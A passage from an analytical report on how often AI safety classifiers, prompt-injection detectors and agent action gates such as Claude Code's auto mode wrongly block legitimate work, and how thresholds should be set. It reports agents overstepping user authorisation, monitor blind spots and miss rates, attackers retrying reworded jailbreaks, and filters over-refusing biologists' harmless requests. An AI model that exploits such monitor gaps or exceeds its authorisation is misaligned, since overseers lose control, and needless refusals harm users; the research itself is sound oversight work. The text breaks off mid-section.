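Better training and new thresholds reduced the rate from 44% to about 1.74% under the same constitution. The well-known figure of 0.38% comes from a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons, so part of the improvement reflects narrower rules. That figure is the increase, in percentage points, over the model's own refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from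 86% to 4.4%, but needed 23.7% more computing.

Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for the next version over a month of live traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop and reports about 1% extra computing.

The 87% is not a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the 2025 design, with rules covering all four kinds of weapon, and it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Measured against that, refusals fell by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one:

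| System | Live traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the rebuilt 2025 design | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 0.073% | 100% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 0.038% | 150% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 27.8% | 8.8 |
| Final two-stage version with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% | 5.1 |

The systems did not all protect the same model, so small differences in refusals may reflect different users. The last vulnerability figure is based on a single discovery. The drop in compute use is much clearer than the drop in refusals.

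### How the two stages work

1. As the model writes its answer, a probe calculates a weighted sum of numbers from the model's internal activity. The system averages the probe's score over neighbouring words, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it.
2. If the score stays below a fairly low threshold, the user gets the answer as normal. This happens with about 94.5% of traffic.
3. The other 5.5% goes to a stronger classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
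4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. It refuses only if the combined score passes a second threshold.

Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500. The second stage therefore clears more than 99% of what reaches it. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the final false positive rate is roughly:

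share of harmless exchanges escalated × share of those refused = 5.5% × 0.9% ≈ 0.05%

The first threshold has to be loose because the second stage never sees what the probe lets through. If the probe caught only 90% of harmful exchanges, the whole system could never catch more than 90%, however good the second classifier was. If the probe caught 99% and the second stage recognised 95% of those, the system would catch about 94%. (These detection rates are invented.)

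Two stages help much less if both make the same mistakes, because the second then confirms the first one's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But they measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so it is only indirect evidence about harmless requests. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than ordinary classifiers did, so scientists depend especially on the second stage to correct these false alarms.

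OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether the content is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only what the first one flags.

### Refusals that are correct

The paper counts every refused query in its 0.05% figure, including some from people who really were looking for help with weapons. The figure is therefore a refusal rate, not a false positive rate, although Anthropic's summary calls it a rate "on harmless queries".

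The gap between the refusal rate and the false positive rate depends on how common attacks are. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, as in the example service at the start of this report, then at most 2% of the refusals were correct and the two rates are almost identical. If 1 in 5,000 is harmful and the system catches them all, then 40% of the refusals were correct and the false positive rate is 0.03%. The 0.05% refusal rate is therefore roughly the highest the classifiers' false positive rate could be on that traffic. This figure excludes requests that the model itself declined.

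### Benchmarks of harmless requests

Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting requests they have already judged harmless, so that every refusal counts as an error. XSTest, an early collection, has 250 handwritten prompts that look dangerous but are safe. Its successor, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of refusals in criminal law.

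Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on these and newer collections in August 2026. For Anthropic's Opus 5, Jordan separated requests that a classifier blocked from those that the model itself declined:

| Benchmark | Blocked by Opus 5's classifier | Declined by Opus 5 itself | Declined by the five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
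| XSTest | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4–2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4% | 6.2% | 7.0–32.8% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.2–45.2% |

XSTest is now nearly solved, but the newer collections are still difficult. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounts for almost three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals, so training the model to be more helpful would not fix most of them. The same classifier blocked 16.3% of StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, slightly less than the share it blocked of the supposedly harmless OR-Bench-Hard. This is probably because the classifier covers only a few subjects and the model handles the rest. The model itself declined 81% of StrongREJECT.

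OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and is better at avoiding unnecessary refusals. These claims concern the model's own answers and don't show how often the monitors around it are wrong.

These rates are hundreds of times higher than 0.05% mainly because the benchmarks contain almost only borderline requests. People mostly ask chatbots for things that a reasonably accurate classifier wouldn't flag, such as a recipe or a polite email. If 1 live request in 1,000 resembled those in OR-Bench-Hard, and a classifier blocked 17.4% of those and nothing else, it would block only 0.017% of live traffic. Benchmarks are useful for comparing two versions of a classifier, but developers can't use them to predict how often it will block real users.

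How often the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers blocked harmless requests depended heavily on the kind of request. They added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on general traffic, but in chemistry conversations they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model declined. They blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which is written at graduate level. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, probably in part because small classifiers handle advanced chemistry poorly.

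### Detectors that react to trigger words

Some classifiers look for prompt injection, which is text planted in an email, web page or other source to give an AI agent new instructions. They check what the agent's tools return and remove anything that looks like an attack. Many have learned to react to particular words rather than actual instructions.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test of over-flagging made up of 339 harmless sentences. Each contains one, two or three trigger words, which are unusually common in attacks. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a safety classifier called Granite flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. Two other classifiers flagged none. But NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score. Besides trigger words, defences also react to a text's position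 and topic, according to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026).

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught. It still flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public collections. Moving the threshold didn't solve this. None of the detectors they trained could keep F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than 10% of those prompts. Training on extra examples of tricky harmless text nearly eliminated the errors on specially prepared prompts, but many remained on the public ones. Shire and Kim warn that these stress tests don't estimate error rates in ordinary use.

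Detectors also flag ordinary text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the output of agents' tools when no attack was present, and their false positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with very high confidence. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Each task involved three or four outputs on average, and a single flag can stop a task, so ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

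Meta's Prompt Guard 2 did much better and would have stopped at most 2.1% of the AgentDojo tasks. The smaller of its two versions flagged none of the harmless outputs, but it flagged 21.3% of a set of 2,386 security-related documents in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026). Many of those documents quote or discuss attacks, as security reports must.

A detector can avoid false alarms and still catch most attacks. Horizon-Labs, the best detector in Liu's comparison, also flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, and it caught 82% of the attacks there at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. At the same false positive rate, PIGuard caught 2% of the AgentDojo attacks, although it caught 95% on another benchmark whose material was in its training data. Liu attributes Horizon-Labs's performance to training on the kind of text that agents process.

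### Who gets blocked

Biologists face some of the highest refusal rates for harmless requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for help with protein design, using matched prompts that differed only in the protein and its level of risk. When the target was a harmless human protein, four Claude models refused between 32% and 77% of requests and GPT-5.5 refused 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8%, but it refused 96% of attempts in a separate set of 15 clearly harmful prompts.

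Refusal rates also varied with the type of work. The Claude models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of those to design an enzyme. Nearly all their refusals gave the same general policy reason, which suggests that a filter blocked the requests rather than the models judging each one. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, with no improvement on the riskiest proteins, because both versions refused every request involving them.

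The researchers work for an AI science company, which has an interest in fewer refusals. They didn't test disguised attacks, so their results can't show whether the stricter filters stopped more jailbreaks. Still, it is very ordinary for a biologist to ask about a harmless human protein.

Explaining that a request is legitimate may not prevent a refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that some claims of legal authority made small models more likely to refuse, and it cites similar findings for stated authorisation in cybersecurity.

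As with Fable 5's fallbacks, a low average block rate can hide much higher rates for some users. Suppose biologists send 1 request in 1,000, and a classifier blocks 26% of their harmless requests, as the 2025 classifiers did with GPQA's chemistry questions. If it blocks 0.024% of everyone else's, the overall rate is about 0.05%. A biologist who sends 20 harmless requests a day would have about five blocked daily, while anyone else sending that many would have one blocked about every 200 days.

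## How often do monitors of AI agents stop legitimate actions?

Anthropic reports that auto mode, the action gate in Claude Code, wrongly stops about 1 in 250 harmless actions. In an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, it wrongly stopped 1 in 5. Both figures can be right, because whether a gate should stop an action often depends on what the user wanted, and some requests make that much clearer than others.

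How often monitors stop legitimate actions now matters to more people. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has become the default on every plan, so many users will have it without choosing it.

### What auto mode checks

Auto mode leaves file edits inside the project folder unchecked because the programmer can undo them. For riskier actions, its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (its commands and requests to other software), but not the agent's explanations. It also doesn't read the results of earlier tool calls, because an attacker could have hidden instructions in them.

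This makes the classifier harder to fool, but it can also hide the evidence that an action is legitimate. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier sees a command to cancel a job with a number the user never mentioned. It can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

When Anthropic let the classifier also read the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that go beyond what the user authorised. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The rules also treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

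The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons through the decision. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
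| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Assuming nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 harmless calls, and the second stage cleared all but 40 of those. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

The 17% miss rate reflects about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample is small because it includes only dangerous actions that an agent attempted in a real session and that somebody noticed. The 0.4% rate of wrongful stops is based on far more data, but all of it came from Anthropic's own employees. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, so a company that hasn't listed its own servers and cloud storage as trusted would probably get more wrongful stops.

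In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. One likely drawback is that a classifier that demands more explicit permission will stop more actions that users wanted.

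### A test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on a set of 128 requests called AmPermBench. The requests ask an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart faulty services or delete stored files. Some name the exact target, while others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The researchers also varied how many targets fit the description and whether a mistake would affect a system that other people were using.

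For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second Claude model compared each action with the rule. A person rechecked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Permitted actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) |
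| The 160 that the classifier checked | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
| The 93 file edits that it did not check | 0 of 42 | 51 of 51 |

The file edits affect both overall rates because auto mode doesn't check them and so couldn't block any, rightly or wrongly. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited a file in the project folder that recorded the jobs or services. The classifier wrongly blocked nearly a third of the permitted actions it did check.

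Most of the wrongful stops involved riskier systems, where auto mode blocked 16 of 46 permitted actions, compared with 6 of 65 on low-risk systems. Some extra caution makes sense when a mistake could disrupt other people's work, but here it only reduced the miss rate from 88% to 75%.

Restarting services accounted for 13 of the 22 wrongful stops. Even so, the agent safely completed 59% of the 32 restart tasks with auto mode, compared with 44% without it, a difference of five tasks. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to the gate blocking unauthorised restarts, but they counted only one correct block on those tasks. Chance differences between the runs may explain much of the improvement.

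### Why the two results differ

Most of what a coding agent does, such as running tests, is well within what the user authorised. AmPermBench, by contrast, puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. If 1 in 100 of the harmless actions in Anthropic's sample resembled the permitted ones that the classifier checked in AmPermBench, and the classifier blocked 31.9% of those, the blocks would account for 0.32 percentage points of its 0.4% false positive rate.

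Overreaching actions were also common in AmPermBench, at 142 of 253. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found frequent overreach in three coding agents, including Claude Code. Given instructions of varying vagueness, the agents overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. When overreach is this common, a gate's blocks are often correct even if its false positive rate is very high. In AmPermBench, 27 of auto mode's 49 blocks were correct, a precision of 55%.

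The two tests also differ on what counts as a mistake. In AmPermBench, an agent may cancel a vaguely described job as long as it picks the right one. Anthropic's post says auto mode should block an agent in almost the same situation, where a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match by name. Some of the 22 wrongful stops may therefore be ones Anthropic intended the gate to make. Under the distinction used earlier for Fable 5's biology filter, they would result from a broad rule, not a classifier mistake.

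The 52 overreaching actions in Anthropic's sample came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, so the real miss rate could be higher than 17%.

Both tests measured auto mode as it was in the spring. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Its August announcement has new figures for misses but no new false positive rate.

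### Commands that look identical

Sometimes the classifier can't tell from what it reads whether an action is safe. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, which might tell it to delete the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe twin that had the same request and command but harmless code behind it. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe twins, while 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The classifier ran on an OpenAI model in this test, so the figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic runs it. But a different model would have the same difficulty telling the twins apart if it read the same text.

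The researchers' own checker, a language model that read the whole conversation, was much stricter. It blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it had no evidence of what the commands did. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the checker a short report of the effects. With these reports, the checker blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%.

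Changing the threshold could not have reduced both errors like this. The trial run added only about half a second to each command that went ahead. But the method works only for effects the system can undo. Nobody can recall a sent email or a leaked password, so the researchers had to cut off the network during the trial run. They also designed both the checker and the tasks, which probably makes the result look better than it should.

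### When experts disagree

This problem is unusually severe for security testers. A client pays them to break into some systems and forbids them to touch others, so a command that is routine on one machine can be a crime on another.

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,897 tool calls from AI agents doing this sort of work, on tasks that tempted them to break the client's limits. In one task, an agent that was only allowed to read certain helpdesk tickets tried to reassign a hidden ticket to itself. Five professional testers judged every call and found that 7.7% broke the limits. The researchers then had eight language models judge the same calls, varying how much each model could read.

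The request turned out to be essential. Without it, seven of the eight models caught almost no violations. The two setups that the researchers recommend stopped many legitimate calls:

| Model and what it read | Violations caught | Precision | Legitimate calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier tool calls | 87% | 0.50 | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request only | 94% | 0.39 | about 12.5% |

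The last column follows from the other published figures. An average run has about 49 calls, so GLM-5.2 would wrongly stop an agent about three times per run, and Opus 4.8 nearly six times.

The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that auto mode's classifier ran on in March. Given the same input as that classifier (the request and the tool calls), it stopped only about 2.5% of legitimate calls but missed 57% of violations. Auto mode has different instructions and a second stage, so this isn't a test of the product. Still, like AmPermBench, the result suggests that a 17% miss rate is hard to achieve when an agent works close to the limits of its permission.

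Even a precision of 0.50 depends on violations being fairly common. If only 1 call in 1,000 broke the limits and GLM-5.2 kept the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.012.

It is also not always clear which stops were wrong, because the five professionals disagreed about 11.9% of the calls. When the researchers scored each professional against the majority of the others, the average F1 score was 0.78 out of 1. GLM-5.2's best score was 0.66. No gate can agree with the experts more reliably than they agree with each other, so any model would still make some disputed stops.

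### Small rates over long sessions

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each is another chance of a wrongful stop. If the gate wrongly stops a share *f* of harmless calls, and each error is independent of the others, then over *n* calls:

chance of at least one wrongful stop = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Harmless calls in the session | Chance of at least one wrongful stop at 0.4% |
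|---|---|
| 25 | about 10% |
| 50 | about 18% |
| 200 | about 55% |
| 500 | about 87% |

The evidence from customers is more favorable. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Gusto, a business software company, found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May. That figure includes correct denials, so the share of sessions with a wrongful one must be lower. A Gusto engineer said that when auto mode stopped him, "it made sense". However, Anthropic published the article to promote auto mode, so it probably did not choose customers who were frustrated by the stops.

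One possible explanation for the gap is that Gusto's sessions are short. At a rate of 0.4% per call, it takes only about 26 calls to reach a 10% chance. The same engineer said his own sessions lasted about twenty minutes.

Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that needs an unfamiliar server may trigger the same mistaken block several times, while a session that stays within the project triggers none. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 calls has 0.8 wrongful stops on average. If these stops always came in groups of four, only about 18% of such sessions would have any.

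The classifier also may not check all 200 calls. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is a dataset for comparing monitors, made up of 4,000 real tool calls from Claude Code users who had turned off permission prompts. Only 2,110 of them would reach auto mode's classifier, because the rest were file reads and edits that auto mode allows without checking. If Anthropic's 0.4% applies only to checked calls, a 200-call session with that mix has about a 34% chance of a wrongful stop. If it applies to all calls, the chance stays at 55%, but the classifier wrongly stops nearly 0.8% of the harmless calls it checks. The dataset's documentation warns against quoting a single pooled rate as a monitor's false positive rate.

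OpenAI's version of this gate, Auto-review, checks even fewer actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox where it can edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands but can't use the network. Auto-review, a separate AI agent, reviews only Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate Auto-review's effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

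Seven denials are 0.07% of all the actions but about 1% of those that Auto-review examined. Some of the denials were presumably right, so neither figure is a false positive rate. OpenAI also tested Auto-review on requests that its users had approved, and it agreed with 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% would all be wrongful stops only if the users had read every request carefully. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic examples of overreach.

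At a denial rate of 0.07% per action, a session of 200 actions has about a 13% chance of at least one denial. The rate is low largely because the sandbox limits the damage from most actions without anyone having to guess what the user meant. But Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox, so it could miss a harmful edit to the user's own files.

### How well do people do?

The older way to control a coding agent is to ask the user before each risky action, which stops the agent even when the action is harmless. In OpenAI's example, this would have interrupted the agent 720 times instead of three.

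People respond to frequent permission prompts by paying less attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In March it reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they are willing to object when they read something properly.

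Many users turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Too many harmless interruptions can therefore lead to more misses, because users switch off the checks. This goes further than Axelsson's worry that security officers would stop trusting their alarms.

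Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

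Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and approved only six that they rejected. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The gap is so large that a better experiment probably wouldn't reverse it, but the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Anthropic sells auto mode and was about to make it the default. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, and someone protecting a company's live database might read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for auto mode to judge than the ambiguous ones in AmPermBench.

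The experiment's most important limit for over-flagging is that it didn't measure wrongful stops, so a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The closest available comparison is that users reject 3% of ordinary prompts, while auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls. These figures don't establish that people stop more legitimate work than the gate does, because some of the users' rejections were surely correct, and in others the user may have had a better idea.

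## Where should the flagging threshold be set?

An operator should flag an item when letting it through would do more harm, on average, than stopping it. The formula for this is short, but its result depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false positive, which nobody knows for the most dangerous requests. Operators who cap false positives or daily flags don't have to state that number, but every cap implies one.

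### The cheapest rule

Suppose a classifier gives each exchange a probability *p* of being harmful. Suppose also that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the exchanges it scores at 1% really are harmful, which the operator would have to check against judged samples. Flagging an exchange is then a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and letting it through is a mistake with probability *p*. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging is cheaper when

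*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive

Rearranging gives the threshold:

flag when *p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If a false flag and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, roughly the standard of proof in American civil courts. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1%.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't move the threshold. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, though lawyers often cite high stakes to defend the strict standard in criminal trials. He compares the problem to medicine, where it would be absurd to operate on everyone who is more likely than not to be ill without considering how much surgery helps the sick and harms the healthy.

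The same rule can include the base rate *b*. Let the strength of the evidence be how many times more common a score is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones (statisticians call this the likelihood ratio). If 2% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones get a certain score, its strength is 20. The rule becomes:

flag when strength of evidence > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

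If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the first factor is 99,999. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the evidence has to favour harm by about 10 to 1. An exchange that just meets this standard has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, but the rule flags it because a miss would be so much worse than a false positive.

When a miss is a million times as bad as a false flag, the required strength of evidence drops to about 0.1. The monitor then flags any exchange it has no evidence about, and even one where the evidence favours innocence by five to one. A weak classifier would flag almost everything, because it seldom produces stronger evidence of innocence than that.

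The example service from the first section, with 10 million exchanges a day of which 100 are harmful, shows what this means in practice. Suppose its classifier can run at six settings:

| Setting | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Harmful exchanges caught, out of 100 | Extra false positives for each extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 75 | 36 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 90 | about 270 |
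| Loose | 40,000 | 96 | about 5,800 |
| Very loose | 400,000 | 99 | 120,000 |
| Flag everything | about 10 million | 100 | about 9.6 million |

The operator should keep loosening the setting as long as the number in the last column is below the cost ratio. The best setting is medium at a ratio of 1,000, loose at 10,000, and very loose at a million. Even at the very loose setting, this classifier is good enough to clear 96% of traffic. Above a ratio of about 9.6 million, the best choice is to flag everything.

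This is the best case for broad blocking. Refusing 40,000 harmless requests a day to catch six more harmful ones than the medium setting is right if each miss is as bad as 10,000 refusals, even though it looks ridiculous. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the figure of 10,000. A developer worried about pandemics can pick a million and one worried about subscriptions can pick a thousand, and both can say that they followed the rule, though the first blocks 80 times as many harmless requests. The earlier comparison of a $5 block with a $100 billion attack gives a ratio of 20 billion, which is so high that no classifier makes any practical difference.

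### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a fixed flow of requests. Kaplow thinks this is reasonable when a decision only permits or forbids something in the future, as when a regulator approves a drug. Blocking a single answer is mostly a decision of this type. Kaplow's rule for such decisions has the same form as the one above. It multiplies the number of harmful acts by how often they produce evidence at the threshold and by the net harm of each, then compares the result with the equivalent figure for benign acts.

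Closing an account is also a punishment, and people change their behaviour to avoid punishment. A lower threshold for bans therefore deters some harmful acts and discourages, or "chills", some harmless ones. The size of each effect depends on how many people would only just choose to act under the current threshold. In one of Kaplow's examples, the expected penalty for a harmful act rises from 100 to 110. The increase deters only people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act. If the act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 for each person deterred, but if almost nobody's gain lies in that range, the stricter policy achieves almost nothing. The cost formula doesn't include deterrence or chilling, and Kaplow admits that the numbers needed to estimate them are hard to get.

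Chilling also makes error counts misleading. Suppose a classifier blocks 26% of biologists' harmless questions, and most biologists have given up on the model. They send only 2,000 harmless questions a day, and the classifier blocks 520 of them. The developer then raises the threshold so that the classifier blocks only 5%, and the biologists return and send 20,000 a day. Wrongful blocks nearly double to 1,000, but biologists get 19,000 answers a day instead of 1,480. Kaplow shows that demanding stronger evidence in court can likewise increase the number of mistaken verdicts, because more people feel safe doing harmless things that a court might mistake for offenses.

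Reviewers' time is another missing cost. If a person has to look at every flag, correct flags cost something too, and the threshold becomes:

flag when *p* > (cost of a false positive + cost of a review) / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If a false positive costs $1 and a review costs $4, the threshold is five times as high as it would be without reviews. When the number of reviewers is fixed, the cost of a review is the value of what they would otherwise have caught in that time, which could be much more than their wages.

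Attackers complicate the calculation because they can try again. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of single attempts, and an attacker tries 20 rewordings, each with an independent chance of being caught. At least one gets through 88% of the time. If a lower threshold raises the catch rate to 99%, this falls to 18%, so a formula that considers one request at a time can greatly underestimate the value of lowering the threshold against a persistent attacker. But with 200 attempts, the attacker succeeds 87% of the time even at the 99% catch rate. Acting on repeated flags from one account would probably help more than lowering the threshold again.

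Some misses matter less than they seem to, because the person could have got the same help elsewhere. If only 1 in 100 of the harmful requests that get through depended on the model, the average miss does a hundredth as much harm. The ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false flag then falls from a million to 10,000, and the example service can stop blocking 360,000 harmless requests a day.

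Anthropic uses this idea in its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which rates them partly by how far they take an attacker beyond the tools already available. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic also aims to block Fable 5 from finding a vulnerability only if other widely available models can't find it, although the model's safety margin also blocks many easier ones. If this reasoning is right, the best threshold rises as other tools improve, even when the model and its users stay the same.

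Finally, the operator decides whose costs to count. A developer that counts only its own losses may block too much or too little. Suppose a wrongful block costs the user $5 but costs the developer only 10 cents in lost business. The developer then values false positives at a fiftieth of their true cost. It may also undervalue misses, because most of the damage from an attack would fall on strangers. If it would bear a tenth of that damage, its ratio of miss cost to false-positive cost is five times too high, and it blocks too much. If it would bear a thousandth, the ratio is 20 times too low, and it blocks too little.

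Kaplow cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal to choose the standard of proof for criminal trials that minimises the undeserved harm a person can expect, whether from wrongful punishment or from crime. A developer could set the flagging threshold in a similar way, by imagining someone who doesn't know whether they will be a vaccine researcher whose questions get blocked or a bystander in an attack. That person would still have to guess how likely an attack is, but would have no reason to ignore either error.

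### Capping errors or flags instead

Many operators set the threshold without using the cost ratio. They can cap the false positive rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, or cap the number of flags per day, usually at what the reviewers can handle.

The three methods give very different results on the example service. Suppose the first operator uses a cost ratio of 10,000, the second allows a false positive rate of 0.05%, and the third allows 1,100 flags a day. Then suppose a wave of attacks raises the number of harmful exchanges from 100 a day to 2,000, and all three operators adjust their settings accordingly:

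| Method | Ordinary day: false positives | Ordinary day: harmful caught | Attack: false positives | Attack: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio of 10,000 | 40,000 | 96 of 100 | 400,000 | 1,980 of 2,000 |
| False positive rate of at most 0.05% | 5,000 | 90 of 100 | 5,000 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| At most 1,100 flags a day | 1,000 | 75 of 100 | 100 | 1,000 of 2,000 |

Under the cost rule, the operator loosens the threshold during the attack, because harm is now more common and borderline exchanges are more likely to be harmful. This requires a prompt and accurate estimate of the base rate, and it greatly increases the burden on honest users. The cap on the false positive rate keeps that burden steady and needs no such estimate. The daily cap is the worst of the three for safety, because correct flags use up the quota and the operator has to tighten the threshold in the middle of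 the attack. It is still sensible when each flag needs a person's attention, because flags that nobody reads don't protect anyone.

Each cap implies a cost ratio. On an ordinary day, the medium setting has the lowest total cost only if a miss is between about 270 and 5,800 times as bad as a false positive, so an operator who caps the rate at 0.05% is acting as though the ratio were in that range. The strict setting implies a ratio between 36 and 270. A cap that implies a ratio of 200 is far too strict for an operator who thinks a miss is a million times worse than a false positive. Working backwards from a cap is often easier than guessing the ratio, because people can decide whether they would accept a specific trade, such as 35,000 more refusals to catch six more harmful requests.

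Kaplow gives a good reason not to require a minimum precision. A legal system that deters every harmful act but makes a few mistakes produces only wrong findings of guilt, while courts that convict at random produce only correct ones if everyone misbehaves. A monitor that deters every attacker would also have a precision of zero, because any flags it raised would be false, and an operator with a precision target would want to turn it off.

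### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. In Kaplow's terms, accuracy roughly determines the total number of errors, and the standard of proof divides them between the two types.

This sketch shows the example service's classifier (A) and an imaginary better one (B), with the catches rounded to the nearest five. The horizontal scale is compressed so the points fit.

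```
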